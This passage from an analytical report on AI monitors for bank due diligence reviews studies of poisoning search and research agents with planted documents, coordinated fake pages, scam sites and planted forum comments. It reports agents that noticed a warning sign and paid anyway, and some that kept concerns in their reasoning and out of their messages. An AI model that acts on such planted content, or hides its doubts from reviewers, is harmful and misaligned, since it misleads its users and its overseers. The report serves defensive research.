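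An agent must find a planted document before it can adopt the false answer. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro found at least one planted document in 72 percent of tasks and adopted the false answer in 76.4 percent of those, for an overall rate of 55 percent. With Qwen3.5-397B, it found one in 98 percent of tasks but adopted the false answer in only 51 percent of those, for an overall rate of 50 percent. A bank's customer hands over documents directly, so a monitor will always see them, and the bank's protection depends on whether the monitor questions them. Agents that found a planted document adopted the false answer between 51 and 81 percent of the time.

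### Recognizing a fake and using it anyway

The three language models that ran the open-source systems were also among the five checkers. When asked about the documents one at a time, each of these models judged them all misleading. But as research agents, they adopted the documents' claims in more than half of their reports. The checkers' perfect record shows that the models could recognize these particular fakes. It doesn't show how often they would recognize fakes in general, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any document that a checker believed.

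A checker had to decide whether a single document was true, while an agent had to answer a question about catalysts by summarizing dozens of pages and was not instructed to question any of them. In some WebThinker runs that the researchers inspected, the agent picked up misleading evidence early, stored it and reused it when writing the report.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use websites. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and built 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Each scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, such as a payment. Agents running on six models received ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. The agents took the final step in 11 percent of scam tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other four models fell in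 between.

The researchers then asked the same agents directly whether each site was legitimate or a scam. The agents identified 97 percent of the scam sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them earlier. They mislabeled 0 to 9 percent of the legitimate sites as scams, depending on the model.

The direct question may have made the agents look harder, so the result doesn't prove that they noticed the same signs the first time. Their own words during the runs are better evidence. In 220 of the 492 runs in which a site deceived an agent, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. For example, one site asked for a $150 deposit to a private owner and said it would not count toward the rent. The agent questioned the deposit and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and continued usually gave the user's request as their reason. In 164 runs, the concern appeared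 in the model's reasoning but in none of its messages. If a bank's monitor behaved this way, a reviewer who read only its final report would not see its concerns.

These results are partly encouraging for banks, because a bank asks its monitor something close to the direct question of whether a customer is legitimate. But the published designs split the work into steps, and unless one step is to check whether Merrowby's accounts are true, the monitor works more like the research agents than like the checkers. The scam sites were also easier to judge than a well-prepared customer file, because each was designed to show a warning sign, while the register entry naming Hale as owner shows none.

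### Sources that seem to agree

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of making a false claim look credible. They tested agents running on 13 models with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to choose. Their test system, SearchGEO, supplied stored copies of real Google results and replaced up to three of the ten with invented pages promoting a made-up product or service. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with different kinds of manipulation, for 4,004 runs in total.

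The adversary succeeded if the final answer recommended the made-up product, which never happened with clean results. Over the 264 manipulated runs per model, its success rate ranged from 0.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent against Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the three most successful kinds of manipulation.

| Invented pages | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
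|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page from an apparent authority | 14.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 65.9% |

Planted instructions were much less effective. They succeeded in 0.3 percent of runs on average in this study, and in 0.5 to 8.5 percent of attempts against 13 leading models in a public competition that Gabani (2026) describes in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*. A model can learn to ignore a command in a web page, but it has to read the page's factual claims to complete its task.

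In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash alone, the attack's success rate rose from 39 to 55 to 77 percent as the number of different agreeing pages increased from one to two to three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. The agents apparently treated the three kinds of source as independent, although one party had written them all.

This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a second or third document added little, but their extra documents were all of the same kind, and the first had already persuaded the agents more than half the time. Variety may matter more than quantity, and Merrowby's five records are highly varied.

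### Falsehoods on genuine websites

The pages in these two experiments are fabricated records, but an adversary can also add a false statement to a real, popular website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this with three open-source research agents and 176 questions on 11 topics.

Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. On nearly every topic, at least one of these pages turned up for several different questions, so an adversary doesn't need to guess what a user will ask. For each topic, the researchers simulated a comment of about 13 words on the page that came up most often, praising an invented product or service. They added the comment only to the text the agents received and did not change the live website.

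Depending on the agent, 22 to 37 percent of the reports named the invented product. In runs where the search returned the altered page, 38 to 51 percent did. When the agents saw the comment, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service 45 to 100 percent of the time but an invented cryptocurrency only 0 to 30 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that language models treat unknown cryptocurrencies more cautiously.

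All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rates may be much lower for current systems. Attacking commercial products would have meant publishing falsehoods on the real web, so the researchers only counted the sources those products cited. User-written sites supplied 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748, so products differ greatly in how much they depend on such pages. After the researchers released a draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already planting this kind of content there.

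Of the four experiments, this one is the closest to the case of a company register, especially the British one before its reforms. The planted comment is a false entry, and in both cases a respected source gets its content from people with a stake in it.

The adverse-media agent in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* reads the top ten results for a name. A search for Merrowby would probably be easier to influence than a search for a password manager. Thousands of people have written about password managers, and Chen and colleagues left at least seven genuine results in every list. A small importer like Merrowby might have only its own website, a few directory listings and an article supplied by its publicist.

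### Warnings, filters and second opinions

The simplest defense is to warn the agent. ScamWorld added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and asking the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and reduced task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing. Permission to consult other websites didn't help either. Two models had it but didn't use it in any of 100 runs.

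Zhu and colleagues tried a longer instruction that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. They also tried a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. They tested both on DeerFlow with each of the three language models.

| Defense | Reports that adopted the false answer, by model |
|---|---|
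| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Every defense helped, but the results varied widely by model. With Intern-S1-Pro, combining the two defenses left the rate at 62 percent, worse than either defense alone. The researchers attribute this to the second agent, which searched the same contaminated material as the first and could find the false documents again.

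Chen and colleagues also tested an instruction to examine sources and seek two or three independent ones before accepting a claim. It lowered the adversary's success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent against MiniMax-M2.7. However, three invented pages may seem to satisfy the instruction.

The software around the model also affected the results. When the researchers ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with its default settings, two of them became harder to fool. But Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate on cases with one forged authority rose by 31.8 points. A bank therefore can't assume that a model's test score will hold once the model runs inside the bank's own system.

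Models were also poor judges of their own mistakes. On the consumer-technology questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers. When an answer recommended a made-up product, the model that wrote it rated it 0.61 out of 1 on average. An outside model that didn't know about the manipulation rated the same answers 0.30.

Filters that look for suspicious writing did no better. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that flag unnatural text and found that the planted comments read more smoothly than the genuine ones, so the filters would have tended to discard honest users' writing. Blocking user-written sites stopped the attack but also removed whatever those sites could have contributed. A bank can easily do without Reddit but not the company register, which British rules require it to compare with what it knows about a customer.

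### Better models or weak fakes?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a made-up product in Chen and colleagues' main test, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 2 of 264 runs. Better models may be solving the problem, or these fakes may have been too weak to show how the models would do against a determined adversary.

Several results support the first reading. The same pages often deceived other models, so they weren't obvious fakes. Stronger models generally did better than weaker ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5 percent of runs, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano in 6.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also appeared to succeed for the right reason, often pointing out that the planted pages looked coordinated and basing its answer on the remaining results. To check whether the writing style had given the fakes away, the researchers had a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite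 a sample. When they tested the new versions on GPT-5.4-mini, at most one result changed.

But more capable models aren't reliably harder to mislead. Of the three models Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4 Pro ranked highest on a general intelligence index but was the easiest to mislead when it ran in WebThinker. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the product in its 264 manipulated runs, but in 8 of them it moved its answer substantially toward the adversary's claim. A bank's monitor could similarly lower a customer's risk rating without clearing the file.

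The two most resistant models gave very different results in a side test. Chen and colleagues asked which add-on to install so that an AI agent could handle tasks such as payroll or trading, and planted three pages that agreed about a nonexistent add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. However, when Claude saw only genuine results in ten scenarios about OpenClaw, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight and gave a useful answer in none. It didn't make this mistake with eight other developer tools, so the problem may have been specific to OpenClaw. Still, a monitor that reacted this way to unfamiliar customers would let few adversaries succeed but raise far too many false alarms.

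The side test suggests that the main test may have been easy because models already know the established password managers, so an unknown brand stands out. GPT-5.4-mini ran fewer than 1.4 searches per question on average, and the researchers think it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. For a new kind of product, it had learned less in training, and it believed the pages. A model would likewise have no prior knowledge of Merrowby, or of an honest importer formed in the same month.

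None of these experiments let the adversary learn from failure. Chen and colleagues used the same set of fakes against all 13 models and did not revise the ones that failed. Lorne, by contrast, could change his file after a rejection and apply to another bank.

There is little evidence on the newest models. ScamWorld, from November 2026, includes no Claude Opus, Claude Fable or GPT-6 model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, from the same month, measured how often newer models cite articles containing misinformation or conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 24 percent of its answers when it had no stored information about the user, and in 54 percent when its memory described the user as distrustful of mainstream media. Three OpenAI models never cited any. These figures show that two leading companies' models can differ greatly in the sources they use, but not which models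 an adversary could deceive, because a model can cite an article without accepting its claims.

The near-zero scores are therefore good evidence that some models can resist a few false web pages when they have better information for comparison, but weak evidence about how models would handle a customer file in which the adversary has supplied most of the information.

### The missing test

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used company register entries. Gabani reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. Of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation, most lacked adversarial testing and none measured calibration, meaning whether a model that is 90 percent confident is right 90 percent of the time. The review is one person's reading of the public literature up to May 2026, and banks may run tests that they don't publish.

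Some AI agents already read business registers. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes one that collects filings from the Greek business register. If it can't find a company's financial data there or in commercial databases, it writes "Not Found" in its report instead of inventing figures. This is a sensible safeguard against the model's own errors, but it doesn't protect against false filings. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions from more than seven million notices in the Swiss commercial register. The paper evaluates how well the agent links names and finds information, but these tests don't measure whether the notices are true.

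*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real laundering because it is built from 24 actual cases and 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The agents it tests have to trace money through a record of payments, not judge a customer's paperwork.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the closest thing to a faulty-register test, compares how language models judge legal citations with an intact register of clauses and with a damaged one. The register lists a clause as in force if it has no record of an amendment, which could mean that nobody amended the clause or that the register missed the change. A bank faces a similar ambiguity when a company's entry names no owner besides Hale. But in the legal test, nobody like Lorne is trying to deceive the register's readers.

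No published study appears to have given a due-diligence agent a company register with false entries and measured how many it caught. Researchers could do this by adapting Li and Wang's benchmark of 100 simulated know-your-customer (KYC) cases, which already have fixed correct answers. They could alter a copy of each case so that the register names the wrong owner while another document points to the real one, and use the unaltered cases to measure the false-alarm rate. They would also need to change the benchmark's prompt, which tells the agent to trust only its tool results.

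## How much can a monitor learn from records its target may have written?

A monitor that failed such a test might have read the records badly, or the records might have contained nothing that revealed the false owner. A better model can fix only the first problem. The two problems can be told apart in principle, because any set of records limits how well even the best reader could do.

### A ceiling for any model

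Suppose a bank knew how often honest and illicit customers submit each kind of file. No bank does, and these figures are invented.

| What the file looks like | Honest customers | Illicit customers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 80% | 60% |
| One document missing | 15% | 20% |
| Two documents contradict each other | 5% | 20% |

The bank does best by flagging every kind of file that illicit customers submit more often than honest ones, which here means the last two rows. This catches 40 percent of illicit customers and wrongly flags 20 percent of honest ones, a gap of 20 points. Flagging only the contradictions would give a gap of 15 points. The largest possible gap is called the total variation distance (TV) between the two columns. It ranges from 0, when the columns are identical, to 1, when they have no kind of file in common.

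The general proof takes a few lines. Let p(x) be the share of illicit customers who submit file x, q(x) the share of honest customers who do, and d(x) the probability that the monitor flags that file. The detection rate is the sum of p(x)d(x) over all files, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of q(x)d(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] d(x)

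Since d(x) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest when d(x) is 1 wherever p(x) exceeds q(x) and 0 everywhere else. What remains is the total excess of p over q, which is the total variation distance, so

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

This is a standard result, and Tulsiani's (2025) lecture notes, *Information and Coding Theory*, give a slightly different proof. It holds however the monitor arrives at d(x), so the ceiling is the same for a clerk with a checklist and for the most capable language model.

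If illicit customers imitate honest ones perfectly, TV is 0 and the monitor does no better than flagging customers at random. If it flags 2 percent of honest customers, it will also flag 2 percent of illicit ones. The bank in the earlier false-alarm example would then catch 20 of its 1,000 illicit customers. To catch 800 at the same false-alarm rate, it would need records with a TV of at least 0.78.

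A monitor can't always reach the ceiling. With the invented figures, a bank that tolerated 2 percent false alarms could flag 40 percent of the contradictory files and would catch 8 percent of illicit customers, although the inequality alone would allow 22 percent.

A monitor can't escape the limit by looking things up. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, apply the same inequality to automatic checks on software and point out that it covers "everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records". For a bank, x is the whole file: the applicant's packet, the register entry, the press search and the bank's own ledger. Another database raises the limit only if its contents differ between honest and illicit customers in some way that the rest of the file doesn't already show.

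A false-alarm rate averaged over all customers can also hide which customers are wrongly flagged most often. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows this for software that tries to recognize AI-written essays. Some students naturally write much as an AI does. Suppose the writing of 10 percent of students is within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of AI text. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75 percent of those students, or 7.5 percent of all students. If the university capped every student's risk of a false accusation at 1 percent, the detector could catch at most 6 percent of AI essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

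Lorne is in a better position than the AI in this example because he can choose which kind of honest company to resemble, and it doesn't have to be the average one. Suppose one honest customer in ten is a young firm with a single director, a single owner and short accounts, and every illicit applicant copies that type perfectly. The TV across all customers is a high 0.9, but the bank can only use that difference by flagging every firm of this type, and the records don't help it tell which of those firms are illicit.

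### Adding up the evidence

The total variation distance describes a whole population of files. To judge one customer, a bank can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far each record should change its opinion. Suppose honest firms always have a certain record, such as a letter from another bank, and illicit firms successfully fake it with probability *f*. Seeing the record then multiplies the odds that the customer is honest by 1/*f*.

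If 900 of 1,000 applicants are honest and 100 are illicit, the odds that an applicant is honest start at 9 to 1. The real share of honest applicants is probably far higher, but these numbers make the arithmetic easier. All 900 honest applicants have the letter. If *f* is 0.2, so do 20 of the illicit ones, and the odds of honesty among applicants with a letter are 900 to 20, or 45 to 1.

| Records the bank has seen | Illicit applicants still in the pool | Odds of honesty | Share illicit |
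|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| One, *f* = 0.2 | 20 | 45 to 1 | 2.2% |
| Three independent, each *f* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1,125 to 1 | 0.09% |
| Three that one party faked together, *f* = 0.2 | 20 | 45 to 1 | 2.2% |
| One, *f* = 0.9 | 90 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |
| Three independent, each *f* = 0.9 | 72.9 | 12.3 to 1 | 7.5% |

If a bank checks 100 illicit applicants against three independent records, and each record removes four-fifths of those who remain, fewer than one is left on average. But if the 20 applicants who can fake one record can fake all three, the second and third records remove nobody. A bank that treated these linked records as independent would overstate the odds that an applicant who passed all three checks is honest by a factor of 25.

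Most real cases fall between these extremes. The number to ask for is the chance that an adversary who has already faked the earlier records can also fake the next one. If that chance were 0.8 for both the second and third records, 12.8 illicit applicants would remain and the odds would be about 70 to 1, much closer to 45 to 1 than to 1,125 to 1.

This gives us a way to measure independent corroboration. A second source corroborates the first to the extent that faking the first doesn't make the second easier to fake. A commercial database that copies the register therefore doesn't change the odds, and Merrowby's accounts add little to its register entry. The search agents that Chen and colleagues tested seem to have missed this kind of dependence when they trusted three agreeing pages by the same author.

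A second AI model does not count as a second source if it reads the same records. Cao and colleagues cite a 1986 finding that independently written programs do not necessarily fail independently, so they treat who wrote a check and what evidence it uses as separate questions.

It takes 16 independent weak records, each with an *f* of 0.9, to provide as much evidence as one with an *f* of 0.2, so a long file doesn't mean that a customer has been well checked.

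Honest firms don't always have the record. If only 90 percent of them have the letter and *f* is 0.2, a letter multiplies the odds that a firm is honest by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a missing letter divides them by 8. An honest firm that started at 9 to 1 would fall to roughly even odds without a letter. The more a bank relies on a record, the more it hurts honest customers who lack it, and new companies lack many records.

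### What makes a record hard to fake

The value of *f* for a document can change with the price of faking it. Suppose a convincing bank letter costs an adversary £10,000 and only 20 of the 100 illicit applicants expect to make more than that from the account. Then *f* is 0.2. If the price falls to £100 and 90 of them would pay it, *f* rises to 0.9, even though honest firms' letters look the same. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes such a fall in price for realistic identity documents, and adds that attackers can now keep producing versions until one looks right.

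Economists have studied this problem since Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which asked how employers can judge workers whose ability they can't observe. Spence assumed that education takes less effort for able workers. Everyone could get hired more easily by studying longer, but the extra study isn't worth the effort for less able workers. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behavior, employers can therefore use education to identify able workers, even if it teaches nothing useful.

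A record is informative when it is worth getting for honest customers but not for dishonest ones. Suppose an account is worth £5,000 to an honest importer and £50,000 to Lorne. A record that costs the importer £200 and Lorne £60,000 will separate them, but only Lorne would pay a flat application fee of £10,000. Spence's workers all earn the same wage from the same degree, whereas a launderer may gain far more from an account than an honest firm does. Paperwork that burdens everybody equally can therefore deter honest customers and still let launderers through.

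*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, provides good evidence that a signal becomes less informative when it becomes easy to produce. Before language models, tailoring an application more closely to the job by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After workers began using language models, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired.

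Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model on the earlier data and simulated the market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The other information on the site, such as a worker's reputation, did little to replace the written signal because it explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

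A signal can stay informative even when it is cheap to imitate. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output that employers can't tell from the workers' own. Employers can still identify every worker's ability in equilibrium, because abler workers submit more output than less able workers find worth buying. But unless AI is very cheap, the most able have to work harder than before. As the price of AI approaches zero, the gain from standing out disappears. A bank could likewise ask for more documents as each one becomes easier to fake, but honest customers would do much of the extra work.

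In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), applicants' access to generative AI can either reduce or increase an evaluator's mistakes. A bank might make fewer mistakes, for example, if an honest importer who writes poor English used AI to explain a confusing business clearly. But AI would not improve the line in the file that names the owner, which was already easy to write.

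### Where to set the bar

Spence's employers take the signals as given, but a bank can also choose its rules. A separate line of research studies which rules work best when the other side can falsify at a cost. *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two people who share a risk, one with a steady income and the other with an uncertain income that they can misreport at a cost. Among contracts that give the second person no reason to misreport, the best one keeps the payment constant across the lower range of outcomes, then raises it by less than one pound for each extra pound of income.

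So the reward for a falsified pound has to stay below the cost of falsifying it. Suppose each extra pound Hale declares in Merrowby's turnover costs Lorne 2p in tax and accountants' fees. If the bank raises the account's payment limit so slowly that each extra declared pound is worth only 1p to Lorne, he has no reason to exaggerate, and the bank doesn't need to catch him doing it.

Opening an account, though, is a yes-or-no decision, so the checker has less room to adjust its response gradually. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) analyze a case where an applicant wants approval whatever his true type, the checker wants to approve only good types, and the applicant can secretly alter what the test sees. If he can do so without effort, expense or risk, no test conveys anything useful. The checker should then approve everyone if the average applicant is worth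 approving, and otherwise nobody. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) similarly distinguishes claims that people can misstate this easily from evidence that is harder to falsify. Hale's statement that he owns Merrowby is close to the first kind, apart from the risk of prosecution.

Suppose applicants are either good or bad, and falsifying costs a fraction *c* of what approval is worth. A bad applicant will falsify whenever that raises his chance of approval by more than *c*, so, as Skreta and Perez-Richet show, the gap between the approval rates of good and bad applicants can't exceed *c*. If *c* is 0.3 and the average applicant isn't worth approving, the checker's best test approves 30 percent of good applicants and no bad ones. The checker can sort applicants perfectly once falsifying costs at least as much as approval is worth.

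This limit resembles the total variation limit, but it comes from incentives. The records of good and bad applicants might differ completely today, but they would become alike once the bad applicants learned which differences mattered and found them easy to remove.

With more than two types of applicant, the checker can sometimes do better by setting the pass mark above the true threshold. In one of Skreta and Perez-Richet's examples, applicants are worth −3, 1 or 3 to the checker, and each step of exaggeration uses up a fifth of the value of approval. If the checker passes anyone who appears to be worth 1 or more, the −3 applicant exaggerates by four steps, loses 0.8 of that value and is approved. If the checker passes only those who appear to be worth 3, he would need six steps and lose 1.2, which is more than approval is worth, so he gives up. The applicant worth 1 loses only 0.4 by exaggerating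 to 3, so the checker still approves everyone it should. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) likewise summarizes the general result as a standard above the true threshold, which means some qualified applicants must also make an effort to pass.

This rule is uncomfortable for a bank to adopt because a middling applicant passes only by exaggerating, and an honest firm of the same quality would fail.

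Skreta and Perez-Richet get a more hopeful result when the checker can observe how much falsification occurs. More falsification makes every good grade worth less, which discourages falsifying even if it costs nothing directly. In the two-type case, the best test gives the checker at least half of what it would gain from knowing the truth. A bank can't see Lorne's plans, but if it regularly investigated a sample of letters, it would learn how many were false and could discount the rest.

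*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a similar problem in machine learning as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other sees the rule and may change their own data at a cost. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books.

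The main result covers "separable" costs, where each state has a price and moving to a higher-priced state costs the difference. The school should then set a threshold and raise it by as much as parents would pay to cross it. If it wants families who own at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more, it should require 90. With enough past examples, an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold.

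For due diligence, the more useful lesson from Hardt and colleagues' method is to favor facts that are hard to change, whereas ordinary machine learning favors whatever separated good from bad customers in the past. They tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and treated features such as the number of words as easy for spammers to change. It beat a standard classifier even with modest gaming and when its assumptions about how hard features are to change were partly wrong. By this standard, the number of ownership layers is a poor risk factor for a bank, because Lorne can choose one layer as easily as three, while an honest family firm may be stuck with the three it has.

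The assumptions are strong. For general costs, finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction. A bank also doesn't know what each record costs an adversary.

An alternative is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that it would stay secret, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Cetemen and Ozdenoren describe another option from work by Frankel and Kartik, in which a decision maker can gain by committing in advance to give manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve. The bank judges its current customers a little less accurately, but future customers have less reason to cheat.

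### Do criminals always slip up?

Many investigators would object that this assumes a perfect liar. They would argue that real criminals make mistakes, such as recording a date that doesn't fit, and that a model that reads everything without tiring will find them.

The objection amounts to a claim that the total variation distance is large in practice, and for many criminals it must be. The company that reported a thousandfold rise in its assets, for example, did a poor job of imitating an honest company. Monitors may also be detecting far less than their records allow. Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for games and simulated services, together with checks meant to raise an alarm if the program began to fail. In one game the checks missed 51 percent of failures, although the evidence was in the program's own records. Adding 32 randomly chosen comparisons between recorded quantities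 cut the misses to under 4 percent. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the strongest agent that its checks were the only thing that would call it back. It then wrote checks that missed 6 percent of failures instead of 69 percent.

A monitor that looked at more relations between a customer's records could plausibly improve as much, at least against careless people. But the failures in those experiments came from changes in the environment, and no one was trying to hide them.

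Small slips can also add up. Tulsiani calculates that telling a fair coin from a biased one with 90 percent accuracy takes at least 128 tosses if the biased coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, and at least 3,200 if it lands heads 51 percent of the time. A faint habit in a launderer's payments could therefore become visible over a few years of trading, which is a reason to expect more from monitoring an account than from the decision to open it. But the calculation needs independent tosses, and one person plans all of Merrowby's payments. Once he learns of the habit, he can drop it from all of them.

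Honest customers also make mistakes, and presumably many of the corrections that followed Companies House's identity checks were of innocent ones. If 10 percent of illicit files and 5 percent of honest ones contain a contradiction, finding one only doubles the odds against the customer. Merrowby's odds of being honest would fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1. Illicit files can even be cleaner than honest ones. If every adversary submitted a flawless file and 30 percent of honest firms made some mistake, a flawless file would be evidence of guilt, but a bank that flagged every flawless file would flag 70 percent of its honest customers.

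The belief that criminals always slip also rests on the ones somebody caught, since investigators see few of the files that contained no mistake.

Merrowby's file may contain no contradiction for a model to find, however well the model reads. If Lorne has Hale trade a few garden tools, even the accounts can be accurate. The one false statement is that Hale owns the company, and no other record in the file bears on it.

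Better models also help people who falsify records. Before he applies, Lorne can ask a capable model what looks inconsistent in his file, then correct whatever it finds. If his model is about as good as the bank's, the bank's model will miss most of the inconsistencies that remain. He can still be caught, because some corrections cost money and he can't check his file against records he has never seen, such as the books of a supplier that Merrowby claims to buy from.

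## Which checks are harder to defeat with false records?

Lorne can correct every contradiction he can see, so the checks most likely to catch him use records he can't see or can't change. Several such checks exist, and most would expose a forged bank letter much more easily than they would expose the line naming Hale as Merrowby's owner.

### Comparing registers

A registrar can compare two offices' records of the same fact when the offices learned it from different people. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* suggests checking ownership filings against population registers, tax files, and vehicle and land registries. A population register would expose a listed owner who died before the company existed, or one whose date of birth is wrong. It wouldn't expose Hale, who is alive and gave his real details.

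To expose Hale, the comparison has to test whether he is really an owner. FATF suggests asking whether the person holds the shares or votes, and whether he exercises those rights in his own name or on the instructions of someone undisclosed. Merrowby's share certificates will support Hale, since he and Lorne control the company's paperwork, but outside records might not. A tax office could notice that Hale reported no dividends from a profitable company, or a land registry could show that Merrowby owns the house where Lorne lives. Banks can rarely search tax files, so this work falls mainly to registrars and the police.

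Banks contribute by filing discrepancy reports, though Merrowby's bank has nothing to report. FATF expects many reports elsewhere, so it advises countries to exclude spelling mistakes, rule on reports fairly and give the company a chance to correct its entry. EU registrars may be lenient about reports on older entries because new rules on the format of ownership data won't apply to those entries immediately, according to *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026).

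Companies House gained another source for comparison in September 2026, when it joined Britain's National Fraud Database. Cifas (2026), the nonprofit that runs the database, has more than 800 member organizations that share data on fraud. Identity fraud made up 59 percent of the cases they recorded in the first half of 2026. A match could expose Hale if another member had already caught him fronting for a company, but the database would not expose him on his first job. If one member recorded an honest person by mistake, that person could have trouble with all the others.

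### The international standard

Since its revision in March 2022, Recommendation 24, the FATF standard on company ownership, has required governments to ensure that ownership information is available from companies themselves and from a public register or an equally quick alternative. Countries must add other sources where their risks require it. FATF justifies combining several sources with its own evaluations, in which countries that did so were more effective at preventing the misuse of companies.

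That evidence is weak. Countries with several sources may also have better-funded police, and the organization that graded them also recommends the approach. FATF's grades for customer checks also performed poorly in Allred and colleagues' audit. More importantly, Merrowby holds information about its owner and files the same information with the register, so Lorne controls both sources that Recommendation 24 always requires.

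Campaigners mostly object that the standard leaves too much to governments. Before the revision, Transparency International's *What the global standard on company ownership should look like* criticized FATF for not prescribing how authorities should get ownership information, which led countries to use very different systems. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* welcomed the new text as close to a requirement for central registers. But Thom Townsend, who directed Open Ownership, found it hard to see how the permitted "alternative mechanism" could achieve what FATF wants.

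Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks loose on solutions* (2022) criticized the draft guidance on bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificate. The campaign group pointed out that FATF had required registers because information held by companies and banks wasn't enough, but the draft still let countries rely on that information for existing bearer shares.

Governments don't always follow the standard either. The US exemption for domestic companies became permanent with a final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks had hoped the ownership database would help with due diligence (Sanneh, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, 2026). FATF's 2026 evaluation then rated US ownership transparency "Low" and put the country under enhanced follow-up (Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation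 2026*, 2026).

In the EU, the problem is access to ownership registers. On September 25, 2026, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states that had missed deadlines for the rules on who may see the registers, or had not told the Commission about their changes (listed in Abbott Pugh, *Two months on*, 2026). Access matters most for comparisons across borders. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a major agriculture company (Transparency International EU, *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union*, 2026).

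### Searching a whole register for outliers

Comparing records one company at a time can miss a lie told consistently about hundreds of companies. Jofre of Open Ownership and Knobel of the Tax Justice Network looked for such lies across the whole British register in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (2025).

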